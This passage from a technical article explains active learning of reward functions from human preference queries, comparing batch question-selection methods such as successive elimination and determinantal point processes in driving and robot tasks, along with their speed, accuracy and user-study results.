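The alignment score used in the 2017 simulation is only indirectly related to how well the car drives, partly because it depends on the units of the features. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1, 0.5), which gives a cosine of 0.95. If an engineer divides the second feature by ten, its weights must be ten times as large to describe the same preferences. The true weights become (1, 10) and the learned weights (1, 5). The cosine rises to 0.995, although both reward functions rank every pair of drives as before.

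A more direct measure is regret, the amount of true reward that the person loses because the car optimises the learned weights instead of the true ones. If ξ* is the best drive under the true weights and ξ̂ is the best under the learned weights, then

regret = w_true·(Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ̂))

Because ξ̂ is the best drive under the learned weights, those weights can't give ξ* a higher reward. When both weight vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is m, it follows that

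regret ≤ √(2 − 2m) · |Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ̂)|

A high alignment score limits how much reward the person can lose, but the limit also depends on how much the two drives differ. At m = 0.95, the person can lose up to 0.32 times the length of the feature difference. This loss could be serious if the drives differ greatly in how close they come to another car, but it would be zero if both sets of weights lead to the same drive.

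In later experiments, the improvements looked larger on some measures than on others. When Basu and colleagues simulated people who made no errors, feature questions improved alignment with the true weights only modestly (F = 4.89, p = .02). They had a clearer effect on regret (F = 10.14, p < .01) and a far larger effect on the probability assigned to the exact true weights (F = 374, p < .0001).

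Zhou and Biyik also found a gap between learning a reward function and producing good behaviour when they used the learned reward functions to train controllers for their simulated tasks. The active methods had differed in how well they predicted people's answers, but their controllers performed about equally well, matching or coming slightly below controllers trained on the true reward.

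## Choosing ten questions at a time

In Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 tests, constructing one driving question took an average of 79.2 seconds. At that rate, a person who answered 150 questions would spend more than three hours waiting. A program that chooses questions one at a time has to repeat its sampling and search after every answer, whereas their batch method does so once for every ten questions.

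When the program chooses ten questions at a time, it has to pick the tenth without knowing the answers to the other nine. The ten highest-scoring questions under a single belief also tend to resemble each other, so the answer to one may leave little to learn from the rest. Choosing in batches therefore usually takes more questions to reach the same accuracy as choosing one at a time.

Batches also let several people answer at once, which is impossible when each question depends on the previous answer. But all the answers update a single belief, so this works only if the people have similar preferences. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a model for groups with different preferences. In this model, the answers come from several reward functions, and the program learns each function's weights and share of the answers. People rank several trajectories instead of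 comparing two, and the rankings don't need to be labeled by person.

### Choosing from a pool

Running the 2017 search ten times under the same belief could produce ten nearly identical questions, because small changes to the controls barely affect the score. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore replaced query synthesis with a query pool:

1. Generate 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and calculate the feature difference, ψ, for each.
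2. Draw 1,000 weight vectors from the current belief.
3. Score every pair by volume removal and keep the best 200.
4. Choose ten of the 200.
5. Ask all ten questions, update the belief and return to step 2.

For the driving task, they kept the other car's movements the same throughout the pool. Unlike the 2017 method, the program therefore could not design a revealing traffic situation.

The fourth step is difficult because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh tried four shortcuts:

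- Greedy selection takes the ten questions with the highest scores.
- Medoid selection groups the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. It doesn't use the cluster's average, because there may be no pair of drives with that feature difference.
- Boundary medoid selection first discards every point that lies inside the outer boundary of the 200, then clusters the points that remain.
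- Successive elimination finds the two questions whose feature differences are closest, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

To see how successive elimination works, take the four candidate weight vectors from the earlier example, each with probability 0.25, and suppose that the program has to choose three of these five questions:

| Feature difference ψ | Volume-removal score | Result |
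|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.47 | removed first |
| (2, −0.6) | 0.48 | removed second |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 0.49 | kept |
| (3, −2) | 0.41 | kept |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.38 | kept |

The closest two, (2, −1) and (2, −0.6), are 0.4 apart. The program removes (2, −1) because it has the lower score. The closest remaining pair is (2, −0.6) and (1.5, −0.5), and the program removes (2, −0.6).

Greedy selection would have chosen the first three questions in the table. Their individual information gains add up to 0.69 bits, but together they provide only 0.53 bits because their answers give some of the same information. The three questions that successive elimination keeps provide 0.59 bits together, even though two of them have the lowest scores.

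Swapping the two drives in a question changes its feature difference from ψ to −ψ but leaves the question the same. For example, (2, −1) and (−2, 1) represent the same question, but they are far apart, so a batch chosen using distance to measure similarity could include both.

### A loose guarantee

Bıyık and Sadigh extended the 2017 guarantee to greedy selection and successive elimination. With batches of b questions, the guarantee requires b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy needs, instead of ln(1/ε) times. For b = 10 and ε = 0.05, the 30 questions in the earlier example become 300.

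The proof relies on each batch containing the highest-scoring question in the pool. Greedy selection always includes this question, and successive elimination never removes it, because a question is removed only if it is close to one with a higher score. The proof assumes that the other nine questions remove no volume. It would also hold for a batch containing one good question and nine copies of it, so it does not show that variety helps. Like the 2017 proof, it does not account for sampling errors.

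### Speed and accuracy in 2018

Bıyık and Sadigh first compared the methods on an artificial linear system in which the controls were the features, so the program could produce any combination of features. The simulated person sometimes made errors, with probabilities given by the logistic formula. Averaged over ten runs, successive elimination learned fastest of the four batch methods, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Choosing one question at a time needed fewer questions than any of them.

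All three of the more complex methods did significantly better than greedy selection (p < .05), and successive elimination did significantly better than medoids. But the tests pooled the ten runs across nine different numbers of questions, so they probably overstate the certainty of the ranking, as the 2017 tests may have done.

The other five tasks used simulated people who made no errors. Successive elimination was clearly the best batch method only on Mountain Car and on Tosser, in which a robot throws an object towards two baskets. On driving, the batch methods were hard to tell apart. One-at-a-time synthesis did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, which Bıyık and Sadigh attributed to the search getting stuck at local optima. Choosing from a pool avoids this problem because the program scores every pair in the pool.

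The batch methods were much faster on every task:

| Task | One at a time, seconds per question | Successive elimination, seconds per question | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 14 times |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 | 25 times |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 | 38 times |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 43 times |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 46 times |

The one-at-a-time method also differed from the batch methods in that it constructed its questions instead of choosing them from a pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledged that this could bias the timings, but said that several processors can share the work of generating a pool. They also argued that choosing one question at a time from a pool would still be slow, because the program would have to sample the belief and search the pool after every answer.

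Their timings for driving support this argument. Greedy selection took 5.4 seconds per question, or 54 seconds per batch. Nearly all of that time presumably went on sampling the belief and scoring the pool, since picking the ten highest scores is quick. Choosing a single question from the same pool would therefore take almost 54 seconds. By this estimate, using a pool cut the time per question from 79 to 54 seconds, and batching cut it further to 5.4. A smaller pool would make one-at-a-time selection faster, but might not contain such good questions.

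### Ten people, 150 questions each

Bıyık and Sadigh then asked ten people to answer 150 driving questions each, chosen by successive elimination. After about 70 questions, the learned reward functions produced safe and sensible driving. The researchers judged the driving by eye and held the car's speed fixed, so the program controlled only the steering. They did not test random or one-at-a-time questions with these people, so the study does not show whether batches work better than either.

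Most participants had very similar driving preferences, as in the 2017 study. A later account, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), suggests this was partly because the researchers had told them to aim for safe and efficient driving. The same people's learned preferences differed much more in Tosser, where they could choose either basket as the target. The driving results are therefore weak evidence about whether the method can personalise a car.

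Two of the ten drivers were unusual. One preferred colliding with the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. The estimates of their weights remained more uncertain than those for the other drivers. Bıyık and Sadigh suggested that their answers might reflect a more aggressive driving style, but the second person may have misjudged what the animation showed. The program cannot distinguish a misperception from a preference, and more questions of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

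### Determinantal point processes

The 2024 paper replaced volume removal with information gain and added a new way to choose the batch. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members are different from each other. For a batch of two questions, the probability is

p(batch) ∝ q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the information gains of the two questions, and s is their similarity. The similarity is 1 when the questions' feature differences are identical and approaches 0 as those differences move apart. Two identical questions have zero probability of being chosen together, however informative each one is.

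For larger batches, the formula uses the determinant of a matrix containing all the information gains and similarities. Each question is like an arrow whose length is its information gain, and similar questions point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, so it is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions.

Finding the most probable batch is computationally intractable, so the program builds a batch one question at a time. It starts with the most informative question and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the determinant largest. Suppose one candidate for the second question has an information gain of 0.28 bits and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while another has a gain of 0.15 bits and a similarity of 0.1. Their values of q²(1 − s²) are 0.015 and 0.022, so the program adds the less informative but more distinctive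 question.

Successive elimination doesn't balance the two considerations in this way. It removes a question only when a better one is close by, so it can keep a weak question that is isolated. In the earlier example, it kept (0.5, −1), which provides only 0.07 bits.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, tried an earlier version that used volume removal. They used 100 simulated reward functions for each task to tune how much each question's score counted relative to variety within the batch. For driving, the best setting gave the scores no weight once the program had narrowed the pool to 200 questions.

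For the 2024 tests, Biyik and colleagues simulated 100 people with random reward functions on each of five tasks. The simulated people made no errors and answered 60 questions each, or 90 on Lunar Lander. The researchers also tried simulated annealing, a general-purpose search that looks for the best batch directly, and limited its running time to that of the slowest batch method.

| Method | Overall rank | Seconds per driving question |
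|---|---|---|
| Determinantal point process | 1 | 2.89 |
| Successive elimination | 2 | 3.23 |
| Simulated annealing | 3 | 3.28 |
| Boundary medoids | 4 | 2.87 |
| Medoids | 5 | 2.87 |
| Greedy selection | 6 | 2.85 |
| One-at-a-time synthesis | not ranked | 36.42 |

The determinantal method learned significantly faster than every other batch method on four of the five tasks, including driving (p < .005). Successive elimination was best on Lunar Lander. These results are stronger evidence than the 2018 ranking because the tests used 100 reward functions and summarised each learning curve as a single number.

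Repetition within the batch is probably a large part of why greedy selection does badly. Its poor result in 2018 could have been caused by volume removal's tendency to favor almost identical drives, but greedy selection still came last when used with information gain.

Biyik and colleagues also compared the determinantal method with one-at-a-time synthesis over the first four minutes of computing time. The determinantal method was clearly ahead, but in that time it can produce about 80 driving questions, while synthesis can produce six. The comparison does not count the time people take to answer. If each answer took ten seconds, a question would take 13 seconds with batches and 46 seconds with synthesis, so batches would be about 3.6 times as fast instead of 13 times. The researchers expected that choosing questions one at a time from the same pool would give more information per question,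 but considered it too slow.

### Pools and synthesis in 2026

More recent methods combine pools and synthesis. Nadagouda and colleagues first calculate the ideal pair, then look for a good substitute in the pool. To save computation, they estimate how much less information each available pair would give than the ideal one, and calculate the exact information gain only for the most promising fraction.

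*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) tests a pool and a form of synthesis on the same problem, learning the objective function of a controller that plans a short way ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. The controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. In place of a person, a fixed rule chose the trajectory that settled sooner or, in a tie, the one with the smaller maximum force.

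Both methods started with 20 random comparisons and added 20 chosen ones. The pool method selected from 280 pairs, favouring those that differed from earlier questions and whose answers were uncertain. It also favoured pairs whose two trajectories differed from each other, which avoids identical options. The synthesis method picked a starting state far from those it had already used, then compared the latest learned controller with a randomly chosen earlier one.

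El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared the resulting controllers with one trained on the 20 initial comparisons and all 280 pairs in the pool. Under the rule, the pool method's controller beat this one from 101 of 200 starting states, and the synthesis method's controller beat it from 98, so 20 chosen comparisons were about as useful as 280 unselected ones. The pool method's controller settled in 8.5 time steps on average, compared with 8.9 for the controller trained on all the pairs and 9.6 for the synthesis method's. In 61 of its 98 wins, the synthesis method's controller tied on settling time but used less force.

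The figure of 20 comparisons understates the feedback that these methods received. After each answer, the researchers fitted the objective function twice and kept the version that performed better on ten test runs. They noted that doing this with a real person would require asking for another preference each time. The study also covers only one simple system and one error-free rule.

A second study, *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit from constructing questions. Its method designs the environment as well as the trajectories, which restores the control over the scenario that was lost with the 2018 pool. For each candidate environment, the program draws varied weight vectors from the belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search uses these results to decide which environment to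 try next. In a delivery task, for example, the program can change a street from grass to asphalt to learn how the person weighs a shorter route against a better surface.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated people on each of three tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a range of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 on Lunar Lander, 0.979 on moving a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 on delivery routes. It learned more accurately than a method that chose questions by information gain from a pool of random trajectories in a fixed environment. When the researchers gave this method randomly varied environments, it became competitive with CRED on delivery routes but not on the other two tasks.

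The researchers then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with each of three methods. On the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for the pool with random environments, but the difference was not statistically significant. On delivery routes, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. They had been told which preferences to express, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study did not test whether CRED could learn people's own preferences.

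These results show that a pool of random trajectories can be a poor source of questions, but a better pool might close much of the gap. Basu and colleagues, for instance, had filled their pool with drives that were each the best under some plausible reward function. CRED also needs a lot of computation, because it tests many environments and plans several trajectories in each before producing a single question. Tung and colleagues suggested evaluating environments in parallel to speed this up.
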